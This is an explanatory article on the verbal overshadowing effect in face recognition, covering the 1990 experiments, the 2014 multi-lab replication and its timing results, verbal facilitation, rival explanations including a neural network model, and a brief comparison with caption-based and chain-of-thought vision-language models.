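# Verbal overshadowing: when putting perception into words makes judgment worse

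## What verbal overshadowing is

Verbal overshadowing is an effect in which putting something hard to describe, such as a face, into words can make people worse at recognising it afterwards. The name comes from *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, 1990), which reported experiments on eyewitnesses and on memory for colours. The finding conflicts with one of the better-supported rules about memory, that going back over something makes it easier to remember later. It also matters in practice, because police routinely ask witnesses to describe a culprit and may later ask them to pick that person out.

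Psychologists have since reported similar losses with voices, music, wines and abstract figures. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews these findings. Some researchers also apply the term to judgment and problem solving, where people describe their own thinking instead of a remembered object.

Describing something can also help people recognise it later, an effect psychologists call *verbal facilitation*. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* outlines the usual experiment. People see a series of faces and, directly after each one disappears, either describe it or do something else, such as counting backwards. They then recognise the faces they described better than the others. So verbal overshadowing happens only under some conditions.

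### The 1990 experiments

In their first experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed volunteers a short video of a staged bank robbery (44 seconds long in the copy that other laboratories later used). The volunteers then spent twenty minutes on an unrelated task. Next, half of them spent five minutes describing the robber in writing, while the other half, the control group, listed US states and their capitals. The researchers asked the first group to describe all of the robber's facial features in as much detail as possible and to keep writing for the full five minutes. Straight afterwards, everyone looked at photographs of eight faces, including the robber's, and either picked one or answered that the robber was not present.

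In the fourth experiment, volunteers described the robber or did the control task earlier, right after the video, and then did ten minutes of unrelated work before they saw the eight faces.

Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) give the original counts in *Contribution to Alonga et al (2014). Registered replication report*, and took some of them from Schooler's doctoral dissertation. Nobody still has the breakdown of the errors for the fourth experiment.

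| Experiment and group | Picked the robber | Picked a wrong face | Answered "not present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, described the robber (44 people) | 17 (39%) | 16 (36%) | 11 (25%) |
| First, control (44 people) | 28 (64%) | 10 (23%) | 6 (14%) |
| Fourth, described the robber (37 people) | 18 (49%) | not available | not available |
| Fourth, control (38 people) | 27 (71%) | not available | not available |

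The gap is 25 percentage points in the first experiment and 22 in the fourth, which are large effects for five minutes of writing. The describers may still have remembered a good deal, since they identified the robber 39% and 49% of the time, compared with about 11% for someone choosing at random among nine possible answers.

With groups this small, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 45 points for the first experiment, and from just under 1 point to 44 for the fourth. The assignment to conditions was also flawed, because Schooler and Engstler-Schooler tested people in small groups and gave everyone in a group the same task. Anything peculiar to one session, such as a distraction in the room, therefore affected several people in the same condition. In a large replication of both versions, Alogna and colleagues later confirmed the effect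 but found that its size depends heavily on timing.

Two further comparisons from 1990 used colours and the robber's speech. People who described a colour they had seen were worse at recognising it afterwards, so the harm is not limited to faces. But people who wrote down what the robber had said did not remember the statement any worse, as Schooler (2002) recounts in *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift*.

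The contrast with speech rules out some less interesting explanations. If writing about the robbery tired people, or if any return to the event disturbed their memory of it, memory for the spoken statement should have suffered too. Schooler attributes the difference to how well words fit the material. A description of a sentence can nearly copy it, because the sentence is already made of words, but nobody can copy a face or a shade of green into a paragraph. The comparison is loose, since a face and a sentence differ in many other ways, but the later work on wine, voices and maps started from Schooler's idea.

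Schooler and Engstler-Schooler also found no relationship between writing a poor description and failing at the lineup. In their sixth experiment, they limited the time people had to make the recognition decision, which reduced the harm. The rival explanations discussed below account for these two results differently.

### Lineups, faces and two kinds of error

A *lineup* is a set of faces from which a witness tries to pick someone seen earlier. A *filler* is a lineup member who the organisers know is not that person. A *target-present* lineup includes the person seen earlier, and a *target-absent* lineup does not. The 1990 lineup contained the robber and seven fillers, so it was target-present and "not present" was always a wrong answer. In police work, "not present" may well be the right answer, because the suspect may be innocent.

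People can look at a face in more than one way. *Holistic processing* takes in the face as a whole, including how its parts sit in relation to each other. *Featural processing* goes part by part: the eyes, then the nose, then the mouth. (Researchers also speak of "configural" processing, by which they mean attention to the spacing between the parts. Some treat it as the same thing as holistic processing and some do not, as Nakabayashi (2005), in *The Role of Verbal Processing in Face Recognition Memory*, points out.)

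A classic experiment by Young, Hellawell and Hay, which Nakabayashi describes, shows how strongly people tend to see a face as a whole. They joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another and asked people to identify the top half. People found this hard, apparently because the two halves fused into a new face. It became easier when the experimenters moved the halves out of line or turned the combined face upside down. A witness describing a man to the police can easily write "brown eyes, thin lips, a mole on the left cheek", but will find it much harder to describe the spacing that distinguishes his face from everyone else's.

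A witness might fail to pick the robber because her *discriminability* is low or her *criterion* is high. Discriminability is how well someone can tell the right face from wrong ones, regardless of how willing they are to choose. The criterion is how strong a match must feel before they will choose anyone. If a witness remembers the robber as well as before but has become more cautious, she will pick the robber less often, but she will also pick fillers less often, which makes her more accurate in a target-absent lineup. A witness whose discriminability has dropped is more likely to confuse the robber with the fillers, and becoming more or less cautious can't fix that.

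We cannot tell these two witnesses apart from the percentage of people who pick the robber. The errors in the first 1990 experiment weakly suggest that caution is not the whole explanation. Describers answered "not present" more often than controls, as we would expect if they were more cautious, but they also picked more wrong faces (16 against 10), whereas caution alone should have made them pick fewer. However, a difference of six people between groups of 44 can easily arise by chance, and the experiment could not settle the question without a target-absent lineup.

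### Four ways in which words could do harm

**Words may leave information out.** Five minutes of writing can produce a description that is correct in every detail but still fits thousands of men. A detective who never saw the robber cannot recover what the description omits. The witness still remembers the face, so the omission harms her judgment only if she also comes to rely on her words instead of what she saw. Omission alone therefore does not explain the 1990 results, although it is the most obvious of the four kinds of loss and the only one certain to occur when someone has only an incomplete description.

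**Words may alter the memory or compete with it.** Schooler and Engstler-Schooler originally favoured this explanation and called it *recoding interference*. When the witness describes the robber, she creates a second, verbal memory of him, which is cruder than the visual one and may contain mistakes. At the lineup she confuses the two. If she wrote "long nose" about a man whose nose was ordinary, she is now more likely to pick a filler with a long nose.

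If the description overwrites the visual memory, the original is lost, but if the two memories coexist and compete, the witness might still retrieve the original under the right conditions. The sixth experiment in 1990 tested these two possibilities. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino explain in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing* that people looking at a test picture supposedly reach the accurate visual memory slightly before the verbally biased one, so hurrying them should keep the bias out. Hurrying people did reduce the harm, which favours competition over overwriting.

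**Describing may change how the person looks at the test faces.** In this account, called the *processing shift*, the memory of the robber is intact and the problem starts at the lineup. Writing about noses and eyebrows leads the witness to look at faces part by part, and she keeps doing so at the lineup, where she needs to take in each face as a whole. Schooler had come to prefer this explanation by 2002, and he also read the time-limit result differently. He suggested that describing makes people slow and deliberate at the test, and that a time limit stops them from deliberating. The time-limit result therefore fits both accounts.

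**Describing may change the person's willingness to choose.** Someone who has just struggled for five minutes to describe a face may conclude that she does not remember it well, and so require a stronger match before choosing. This shifts her criterion without changing discriminability. Chin and Schooler credit this proposal to Clare and Lewandowsky (2004).

The last three explanations make predictions that experimenters can check against each other:

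- If recoding interference is at work, bad descriptions should do more damage than good ones, and the damage should fall mainly on the face that the witness described. The missing link between description quality and accuracy in 1990 counts against it.
- If the cause is a processing shift, the quality of the description need not matter much. Recognition of other faces should suffer too, and the harm should fade once the witness goes back to her normal way of looking.
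- If only the criterion has moved, the harm should vanish as soon as the experimenter removes the "not present" option and makes everyone choose a face.

More than one explanation could be correct. Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to operate in different situations, and in principle all of them could affect a single witness at once.

### The same question for AI systems

Some AI systems also put pictures into words before they answer a question about them. A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. With *direct answering*, the model answers without first writing out any reasoning. *Chain-of-thought* is text in which a model reasons step by step before answering. A *caption-then-reason pipeline* turns an image into text and then reasons from the text alone, often with one model writing the caption and another reasoning from it.

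Chain-of-thought and captioning both produce words about an image, but they differ in what happens to the image afterwards. For example, a task like the 1990 lineup involves matching a photograph of a robber to one of eight photographs of candidates.

A caption-then-reason pipeline writes nine captions, one for the robber and one for each of the eight candidates. The robber's reads "man in his thirties, short brown hair, straight nose, light stubble", and two of the candidates get exactly the same caption. From then on the system has only the captions, like the detective who never saw the robbery. If the other six candidates clearly do not fit, it can only guess between the two who match. A more capable reasoning model would not help, because the details that distinguish the two men were lost before the reasoning began.

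A vision-language model that uses chain-of-thought may write the same sentence about brown hair and stubble. But the nine photographs stay in its input while it writes, and it computes each word and its final answer from both the photographs and the text so far. It can still use the distance between the eyes, even if it never mentions it. This is closer to the position of the witness, who still has her memory of the robber after describing him.

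The pipeline loses whatever the caption leaves out. A model that keeps the image need not be harmed by such omissions, but it is an open question whether the written text comes to outweigh the image. In most such models, the encoded image does not change as the text after it grows, so a description cannot overwrite the image as it might overwrite a human memory. The description could still compete with the image, steer the model towards the parts already named, or make "none of these" a more likely answer.

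## How large the effect on faces is, and when it reverses

In the 1990 experiments, describing the robber lowered people's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Later experimenters mostly found a smaller effect. Some found none, and in one common type of experiment people recognise faces better after describing them.

### Doubts before 2014

*A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined the results available at the time. Slides from the US National Academies report its estimate for lineup experiments as a correlation of −0.12 between describing a face and identifying it correctly (95% interval −0.17 to −0.08, from 29 comparisons). If equal numbers of people did and did not describe the face, and about half of all answers were correct, this means that those who described it were correct about 12 percentage points less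 often. Alogna and colleagues later reanalysed the same data in percentage points and also found a gap of about 12 points, roughly half of the 1990 figure.

Results varied a lot around that average. Meissner and Brigham found that harm was more likely when the lineup came straight after the description, and when the instructions pressed people for an elaborate description instead of letting them report whatever came to mind. In earlier experiments by Finger and Pezdek (*The effect of the cognitive interview on face identification accuracy*, 1999), people who went through a cognitive interview, a technique for drawing fuller descriptions out of witnesses, were worse at identifying the face than people who had a standard police interview. A delay between the description and the lineup reduced the harm.

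A more basic worry was publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals publish the experiments that found an effect and leave out the rest. Francis (2012) looked for it by working out how many of 18 published experiments should have found significant verbal overshadowing. Small experiments often miss a real effect by chance, so only four or five of the 18 should have found it, but nine did. Francis concluded that no one could tell from the published experiments whether the effect was real.

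Etz objected in *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?* that every research topic has some publication bias, so testing for it tells us nothing new. The test also assumed that the true effect was the same size in all 18 experiments, which is doubtful if timing and instructions matter as much as Meissner and Brigham thought. But Francis had good reason to distrust the 12-point average, because if failed experiments are missing, the average of the rest will be too high.

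Schooler himself found a smaller effect as he repeated the work, and he wondered whether this "decline effect" was common across science.

### The 2014 replication

The journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science* organised a large replication to settle the matter. Its editors wrote a protocol with Schooler's help, and 31 laboratories in ten countries each registered their plans before collecting any data. All of them used the original video and photographs of eight faces. They assigned people to groups individually, which corrected a flaw in the 1990 design. They analysed data only from White students aged 18 to 25, because the robber was White and earlier work suggested that the effect is weaker for faces of another race.

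The protocol was meant to repeat the first 1990 experiment, but it mistakenly put the 20 minutes of unrelated work after the description instead of before it. In *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, Schooler (2014) admits that he checked the protocol and missed the change. Four researchers, including Meissner, eventually spotted it.

The editors then added a second study with the intended order, and 22 of the laboratories took part. They decided to do this before anyone had analysed the first results, so they were not reacting to a disappointing outcome. The mistaken order was also useful, because it closely matched the fourth 1990 experiment (which had a 10-minute wait instead of 20) and allowed a direct comparison of the two schedules.

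| | Early description | Late description |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | video, description, 20-minute puzzle, lineup | video, 20-minute puzzle, description, lineup |
| Wait between seeing the robber and describing him | none | 20 minutes |
| Wait between describing him and seeing the lineup | 20 minutes | none |
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |
| Loss of accuracy from describing | 4.0 points | 16.3 points |
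| 95% interval | 0.9 to 7.2 points | 12.1 to 20.5 points |
| Range of individual results | from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 14.0 | losses of 10.6 to 29.0 points |
| Loss in the matching 1990 experiment | 22 points | 25 points |

Describing the robber just before the lineup led to about one fewer correct identification for every six witnesses. Describing him earlier, with a gap before the lineup, led to about one fewer for every 25. Publication bias can't explain the result for late descriptions, because Alogna and colleagues included every laboratory's result, and describers did worse in all 22.

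In both studies, the laboratories' estimates of the loss varied no more than we would expect by chance. But every laboratory used the same video of the same robber, and the same lineup. The replication therefore gives a precise estimate for one man's face, and the loss for other faces could be larger or smaller.

None of the 31 laboratories in the early-description study found a statistically significant effect on its own. Counting successes and failures would therefore have wrongly suggested that the effect did not exist.

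Each laboratory tested too few people to detect a 4-point loss. If about half of people pick the robber, a laboratory with 50 people per group has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. It would need roughly 2,450 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point loss, and about 150 per group for a 16-point loss. Pooling all 31 laboratories narrowed the margin to about 3 points, just enough to distinguish a 4-point loss from no loss.

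**Did the effect decline?** The replication's late-description estimate of 16 points is lower than the original 25, but the wide 1990 confidence interval easily includes 16. Schooler mistakenly writes that the original result falls within the replication's interval, which ends at 20.5. For the early-description schedule, the original interval barely includes the replication's estimate of 4 points.

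We can explain most of this without assuming the effect itself weakened. An experiment with 44 people per group needs a gap of about 21 points to reach statistical significance. If the true loss is 16 points, every significant result from an experiment of that size is an overestimate, and people who repeat the experiment should expect a smaller gap.

Schooler accepts that this could be the full explanation, but adds that "I just cannot shake the sense that something else may be going on". His evidence is that his results on problem solving, analogies, music and maps also started strong and then weakened. But we would also expect this pattern from a researcher who runs small experiments and pursues the ones that work. Schooler counts an inflated first estimate as itself a decline effect, so by his definition the replication did find one.

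### Which wait matters

The two schedules differ in two ways. In the late-description study, people waited 20 minutes before describing the robber and saw the lineup immediately afterwards. Either or both of these changes could have made the harm larger. To separate them, researchers would have to vary each wait independently, for example by adding a group that describes the robber immediately and is tested right after.

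In older work, Finger and Pezdek reduced the harm by lengthening the delay between the description and the test, and Meissner and Brigham found the same pattern across experiments. However, a delay may not remove every effect of describing a face. In *The influence of retrieval processes in verbal overshadowing*, Meissner, Brigham and Kelley (2001) varied how freely people reported details when describing a face. This affected their accuracy at the later test, and a delay before the test did not remove the difference.

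Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, came closer to separating the effect of a delay before the description from that of a delay after it. They showed 509 children and adults a two-minute video of a man's face and asked half of them to spend five minutes describing him, while the others named four-legged animals. One group did everything in a single session. Another waited 24 hours between the video and the description, then went straight to the lineup. A third described the man straight after the video and saw the lineup the next day.

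Overall, 39% of the people who described the man identified him, compared with 63.9% of the controls. Dehon and colleagues found that the harm did not differ significantly between the three schedules. This fits poorly with the idea that waiting after the description protects people, since 24 hours should protect them at least as well as 20 minutes.

This comparison is too imprecise to rely on heavily. With about 85 describers and 85 controls on each schedule, the margin of error on a difference in harm between two schedules is about 20 points, so the experiment could easily have missed the 12-point difference that Alogna and colleagues found.

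The descriptions also differed unexpectedly between the groups. People who were tested immediately gave 4.8 details on average, while those who would see the lineup the next day gave 3.7, even though both groups had done exactly the same things up to that point. A gap that size is very unlikely to arise by chance in groups this large, so the groups may have differed in some way other than the schedule.

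The main aim of the experiment was to test whether describing a face also harms children's recognition of it. Memon and Rose had earlier found no harm in 52 children aged eight and nine, who met a stranger looking for his dog. Dehon and colleagues suspected that the sample was too small and that the children had paid more attention to a picture of the dog than to the man. In their experiment, describing the face impaired recognition overall, and they found no sign that the harm depended on age, from seven-year-olds to adults. The youngest children gave fewer details than the adults (2.9 against 5.1), but no more wrong ones.

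A second experiment with 320 people, all tested without delays, gave much the same result. Half of them saw a lineup that didn't include the target. Across both kinds of lineup, 42.5% of describers answered correctly, compared with 69.4% of controls. The face was different from the 1990 robber's, which gives some reassurance that the effect doesn't depend on one man's appearance.

### When describing a face helps

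Verbal facilitation usually appears when people study many faces and describe each one as soon as it disappears. Nakabayashi, Burton and colleagues describe the procedure Brown and Lloyd-Jones used in 2005 in *Dissociating positive and negative influences of verbal processing*. One group described the faces and another did not. The test mixed the original faces with an equal number of new ones, and the group that had described the faces did better. The benefit appeared whether people described separate features or gave overall impressions, such as personality and face shape.

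For experiments of this type, Meissner and Brigham found a correlation of +0.15 between describing and recognition (95% interval 0.06 to 0.23, from nine comparisons). This benefit is about as large as the average harm in lineup experiments. Meissner, Sporer and Susa published another meta-analysis in 2008, on how descriptions relate to recognition. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence from that analysis and later work as mixed on whether longer descriptions help more than short ones, and whether describing impressions helps more than describing features.

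Nakabayashi and colleagues point out that many facilitation experiments showed the same picture at study and at test, whereas almost all overshadowing experiments changed the view. This may explain some of the benefit, since a note such as "shadow under the left eye" may help someone recognise a photograph but not the same man in different light. It can't be the full explanation, because describing still helped when Weatherford and colleagues showed faces from the front at study and at a three-quarter angle at test.

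Describing a face seems to help people recall that particular face and the occasion on which they saw it, not only to make everything look familiar. In an earlier experiment, published in 2021, Weatherford and colleagues included test faces that combined parts of two studied faces, such as the eyes and mouth of one with the nose and outline of another. They told some people to accept these mixtures and others to reject them. People who had described the faces could follow either instruction, while people who had only counted backwards after each face responded to the mixtures in much the same way under both.

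In a 2026 experiment, Weatherford and colleagues showed 209 students two sets of faces, all young White men without striking features who could plausibly have appeared in the same lineup. After each face, students had 30 seconds to describe it or do arithmetic. Some described features, such as eyes and noses, and others described traits, such as honesty and attractiveness. After five minutes of Sudoku, they took two tests. In one, they had to say yes to any face from either set, and in the other, only to faces from the first set.

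The scores below are values of d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone can tell the right faces from the wrong ones. Zero means they cannot tell them apart, and higher values are better. For a person who is equally willing to say yes and no, a d′ of 0.41 means about 58% correct answers, 0.75 about 65%, and 0.91 about 68%.

| Group | Yes to faces from either set | Yes only to faces from the first set |
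|---|---|---|
| Described neither set | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Described only the second set | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Described only the first set | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Students who described one of the two sets of faces did better on the test that covered both. Because they had described only half of the faces they studied, the group scores do not isolate the benefit for the faces they described. Describing features and describing traits helped about equally, so describing a face part by part does not always make recognition worse.

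On the harder test, describing faces helped only the students who had described the first set. Weatherford and colleagues expected this, because students had to accept the faces from that set. But if describing faces helps people remember the occasion on which they saw them, students who described the second set should also have found it easier to reject those faces. Instead, they scored hardly better than students who described nothing.

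Weatherford and colleagues counted the details in each description. Students were slightly more confident about faces for which they had listed more features, but they were not reliably better at saying which set the face came from. When they had listed more traits, they remembered the set better but were not more confident. If this holds for real witnesses, listing many features could make a witness sound more certain without making her more likely to be right.

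The evidence that extra feature details do nothing for accuracy is weaker than it looks. The link between details and confidence has a standardised strength of 0.12, based on 850 descriptions. The accuracy analysis had only about 70 observations, and the estimated link on the harder test was larger, at 0.19, though not statistically significant. Weatherford and colleagues also did not assign students to write more or fewer details, so students may have written more about faces they found memorable and been more confident about those faces for the same reason.

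Weatherford and colleagues collected the data in 2012 and 2013, years before publication. They also did not preregister their predictions. One of the two theories they tested comes from their own 2021 article, so the agreement between theory and data is less impressive than it would be for a new experiment.

### What separates harm from help

The many-face procedure differs from the 1990 procedure in several ways, most obviously in timing. People describe each face within seconds of seeing it and usually take the test some minutes later. The replication suggests that a schedule like this reduces the harm from describing. But timing alone does not seem to make describing helpful, because the early-description study used much the same schedule and people still did slightly worse after describing.

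The number of faces may matter too. Someone who has seen a dozen similar young men has to tell them apart, and noting that one "looks like a troublemaker" gives her a way to remember him. A witness to a robbery by one man has less need of such notes. Nakabayashi and colleagues cite evidence that describing the faces in a series makes them more distinctive in memory, which fits this explanation.

However, describing faces does not always help when people study many of them. In experiments from 2002 and 2003, Brown and Lloyd-Jones showed people a series of faces and then asked them to describe one extra face from memory. Describing it made people worse at recognising the others. Nakabayashi and colleagues also found that describing one item after the whole series impaired recognition of unfamiliar faces and buildings, but not of familiar ones. People seem to benefit from describing each face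 soon after seeing it, but describing a face after the whole series can impair recognition even of faces they did not describe.

The amount of description also differs. The students in the 2026 experiment had 30 seconds per face, while the witnesses in the replication had five minutes for one face and a reminder to keep going. After the first minute, many people have probably written down what they clearly remember and started to guess. This explanation is consistent with Meissner and Brigham's finding about elaborate instructions and with the cognitive interview result.

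Describing a face is therefore most likely to impair recognition when the description is long, written some time after seeing a single unfamiliar face, and followed immediately by the test. It is most likely to help when people briefly describe each of several faces as soon as it disappears. Because these conditions tend to occur together in experiments, we can't yet say how much each contributes.

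### What the timing means for police interviews

Schooler and Alogna et al. both explain that how often the effect harms real witnesses depends on which interval matters. If the harm depends on seeing the lineup immediately after giving a description, it should be rare in practice, because police seldom hold a lineup straight after the interview. If it depends on a delay between seeing the culprit and describing him, it could affect most witnesses, because police rarely interview people within moments of a crime.

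A typical witness has both delays, since she may describe the culprit hours after the crime and see a lineup days or weeks later. Neither study in the replication used that schedule, so neither the 16-point loss nor the smaller effect in the early-description study necessarily applies to her. The replication also used only lineups that included the culprit, so it didn't measure how describing a face affects the risk to an innocent suspect.

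Police need descriptions to find a suspect and to choose fillers who resemble the culprit, but they can control some of the timing. Interviewing the witness early and leaving a gap before the lineup is the better schedule, whichever of the two waits is responsible. On that schedule, giving a description lowered accuracy by only 4 points in the replication.

Weatherford and colleagues suggest that witnesses might benefit from describing a culprit's apparent personality as well as his features. That is worth testing, but evidence from students describing a dozen photographs is too weak to justify changing how police interview witnesses. There is much stronger evidence against asking a witness to describe the culprit's face again just before the lineup, because people did worse after describing a face in all 22 laboratories that tested that timing.

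## How a description can alter or compete with the remembered image

According to the recoding interference explanation, the content of what people write causes the harm. The witness's description, perhaps along with a mental picture based on it, becomes a second memory of the robber. At the lineup, she compares each face with the description as well as, or even instead of, her visual memory. She may not notice, because a face that fits her words can feel familiar.

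People easily make mistakes in such descriptions. In *Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification*, Handler and Frühholz (2021) briefly introduced a man to several classes and questioned the 86 students about him at the end of the lesson. Although the students could answer "I do not recall", 26 gave the wrong eye colour and only 20 gave the right one.

### A description that fits two faces

A description can do harm even if every word is correct. Suppose a witness scores each lineup face from 0 to 10 on how well it matches her visual memory and on how well it matches her description, then averages the two scores. Her description, "short brown hair, brown eyes, light stubble", fits both the robber and one of the fillers. In a second version, she also guesses "long nose", which fits that filler but not the robber. The scores below are invented.

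| | Robber | Similar filler | Different filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to visual memory | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Match to correct description | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Average with correct description | 9 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Match to description with wrong nose | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Average with wrong nose | 7.5 | 8 | 4 |

The correct description halves the robber's lead over the similar filler, from 2 points to 1. If her comparison of two faces has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, her chance of ranking the robber above that filler drops from 84% to 69%. If the description gets the nose wrong, her chance drops to 40%. But the correct description makes her less likely to confuse the robber with the different filler, because it fits the robber and not that filler.

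The correct description harms the witness's judgment here only because she gives her visual memory less weight. If she added the description's score to the full score from her visual memory, the robber would still lead by 2 points. Recoding interference therefore occurs only when people write incomplete or mistaken descriptions and rely on them at the expense of what they saw.

### Encouraging people to guess

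Meissner, Brigham and Kelley (2001) tested whether guessing makes the harm worse. They showed 240 students a photograph of a man for ten seconds and gave them a five-minute puzzle. Three groups then spent five minutes describing him on a sheet with 25 numbered lines, while a fourth listed US states. The first group had to fill every line, even if they felt they were guessing. The second was told to report only details they were confident about, and the third had the usual instructions to describe him in as much detail as possible. Everyone then tried to find him in a lineup of six and could answer "not present".

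| Group (60 people each) | Correct details | Wrong details | Picked the man | Picked a wrong face | Answered "not present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only confident details | 3.0 | 0.1 | 63% | 25% | 12% |
| Usual instructions | 4.4 | 0.5 | 52% | 31% | 17% |
| Fill every line | 7.4 | 0.8 | 27% | 58% | 15% |
| No description | – | – | 42% | 35% | 23% |

People who had to fill every line did worse than every other group, and people who reported only confident details did better than those who described nothing. Half of each group waited 30 minutes before the lineup, but among those who had to fill every line, 27% picked the man whether or not they had waited. The usual instructions did no detectable harm, so this experiment did not reproduce ordinary verbal overshadowing.

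Chin and Schooler object that filling 25 lines is hard enough to make people doubt their memory, which could make them more cautious about choosing a face. The errors don't fit that explanation well, because the people who had to fill every line picked more wrong faces than the others and did not answer "not present" more often.

The errors don't fit recoding interference perfectly either. People who had to fill every line wrote only slightly more wrong details than people given the usual instructions, a difference that could be due to chance, and about nine in ten scorable details were correct in both groups. Yet people who had to fill every line were 25 percentage points less likely to pick the man. The scoring may have missed some errors, because the raters could not mark vague details such as "round head" as right or wrong, and this group wrote more of them. But the extra writing might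 also have done harm in a way unrelated to errors, for example by making people look at the lineup faces part by part.

### Other people's descriptions

If the content of a description causes the harm, reading someone else's description should cause it too. Dodson, Johnson and Schooler (1997) found that people were worse at recognising a face after either writing a description of it or reading one.

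Dodson and colleagues also warned some people at the test that they might have competing memories of the face. The warning eliminated the harm among people who had read a description, which suggests that their visual memory had survived and that they could set the words aside. It did not help people who had written their own description, and may have made them worse. This may be because a witness who invents a detail while searching her memory has trouble distinguishing it from the details she saw, whereas she knows that a stranger's description came from someone else.

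In a second experiment, Meissner and colleagues found a similar pattern. They gave some students a twelve-detail description of the man, in which they had changed his brown hair to auburn and his clear skin to rough to match fillers. Other students wrote their own descriptions and had to fill every line.

| Group (30 people each) | Picked the man, no warning | Picked the man, after a warning |
|---|---|---|
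| Read a description with two false details | 30% | 47% |
| Wrote a description, filling every line | 27% | 23% |
| No description | 57% | – |

The warning seemed to help only the readers, but a gain of 17 points between groups of only 30 can easily arise by chance. Meissner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the warning's effect on readers and its effect on writers. This experiment is useful mainly because it agrees with the one by Dodson and colleagues.

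The study also had no group that read an accurate description, so we can't tell whether the two false details caused the harm or whether reading any list of facial features would have done the same.

Research on misleading suggestions gives some support to the idea that people's own words are harder to discount. Lane and Zaragoza compared people who wrote descriptions of items that an experimenter had falsely suggested with people who read the same descriptions. The writers were more likely to develop false memories of the items. However, they were also better at remembering where the items had come from, which does not fit well with the idea that people forget the source of details they wrote themselves.

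### A neural network that reproduces the harm

Schooler came to prefer the processing shift partly because two findings seemed to rule out recoding interference. Several experiments had found no link between the quality of a description and accuracy at the lineup, and in others, describing one face had made people worse at recognising a different one. Hatano, Ueno and colleagues (2015), in *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, built a small neural network to show that recoding interference could produce both results.

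The network's input layer receives a blurred picture of a face, its visual layer produces a sharp picture, and its verbal layer has one unit for each of six descriptions: drooping or slanted eyes, a long or button-shaped nose, and thick or downturned lips. All three layers connect through a hidden layer of only 20 units, so pictures and words share the same internal representation.

Hatano and colleagues made 64 simple faces by combining four kinds of eyes, four noses and four mouths. Each phrase describing a feature fits two of its four kinds. "Drooping eyes", for example, can be big or small. A full description therefore fits eight faces (two kinds of eyes, two noses and two mouths) and cannot identify any one of them.

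The researchers trained the network on half the faces, the "old" ones, and kept the other half as "new" ones. It learned to turn a blurred face into a sharp one, a blurred face into words, and words into a sharp face. It could never fully reconstruct a face from words, because the same words fit several faces.

To simulate describing a face, the researchers switched on three verbal units and let the activity spread through the network. Then they presented a blurred test face. In one example, the words for a face the network had already learned pushed the hidden layer close to its usual state for that face. When they then presented a similar new face, the hidden layer stayed near that state, and the network produced the learned face instead of the new one.

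They measured how familiar a face was to the network by how close the units in the visual layer were to fully on or fully off. For a unit with activity *a* between 0 and 1, the score is *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) + 1. A unit at 0.5 scores 0, a unit at 0.9 scores 0.53, and a unit fully on or off scores 1. If the average across the visual layer was above 0.942, they counted the face as "old". They repeated the training with five networks and averaged the results.

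| Words switched on before the test face | Correct "old" or "new" answers |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| All three fit the test face, whether old or new | 50% |
| All three fit old faces, but the words do not fit new faces | 66% |
| Two of three fit old faces, one of three fits new faces | 54% |
| One of three fits old faces, none fits new faces | 62% |
| Words for an unrelated face, switched off at the test | 50% |

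A perfectly accurate description of the old faces reduced recognition accuracy to 50% if it also fitted the new ones. Accuracy did not detectably fall when a description was mostly wrong about the old faces but entirely wrong about the new ones. An experimenter who scored only how well descriptions fitted the target could therefore find no link between that score and recognition accuracy, even though the descriptions caused the whole impairment. This agrees with experiments that Hatano and colleagues cite, in which describing a face impaired recognition when the fillers looked like the target but not when they looked different.

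The last row reproduces the harm from describing a different face. The unrelated words left the hidden layer far from the state needed for the test face, and it did not reach that state in time.

These results show that recoding interference can explain the two findings, but not that it is the correct explanation. The comparison with people is also rough. Hatano and colleagues set the familiarity threshold to bring the network's accuracy close to the 64% of the 1990 control group, but guessing gives 50% in the network's task and only about 11% in the 1990 lineup. The simulated description therefore reduced the network to chance, while people who gave descriptions did much better than chance.

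Some of this fall may come from the threshold rather than from a reduced ability to distinguish the faces. When the words fitted both kinds of face, all five networks scored 50%, as they would if they gave the same answer to every face. Yet in some of the networks, the familiarity scores of old and new faces did not overlap, so a different threshold would have separated them perfectly.

The simulated description also changes only the network's current activity. The network's memory of the faces is stored in the strengths of its connections, which stay the same. The model resembles the processing shift, which also leaves the memory intact. Hatano and colleagues compare the effect to priming, in which something a person has just seen or thought about influences the next response. Such an effect should fade with time, which would help explain why describing a face does more harm just before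 a lineup, but not why a 30-minute delay made no difference to the people who had to fill every line.

### Features that everyone in the lineup shares

Police usually choose fillers who match the witness's description, so a vague description may fit everyone in the lineup. In the *diagnostic-feature account*, a feature is diagnostic if it helps tell the culprit from the fillers. Being young, White and male doesn't help if everyone in the lineup is a young White man. In *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes suggest that people who wait before describing a face have forgotten more of it and write a more generic description. If they then rely on that description at the lineup, they give too much weight to features that all the faces share.

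To test this, they counted 20 words in more than 1,900 descriptions of the robber from the 1990 video. They judged that ten of the words helped to distinguish him from the fillers and the other ten did not. People who described him immediately used more distinguishing words than those who waited 20 minutes, though the difference was small (about a fifth of a standard deviation). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many features they mentioned that he shared with the fillers. The later descriptions were therefore more generic because they contained fewer distinguishing details.

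Wilson and colleagues then gave each of 128 students one description and asked them to pick the robber from eight faces. The robber's face was always included, and the students had to choose someone. About 14% of those who read an immediate description picked him (about nine of 63), compared with 3% of those who read a late one (about two of 65).

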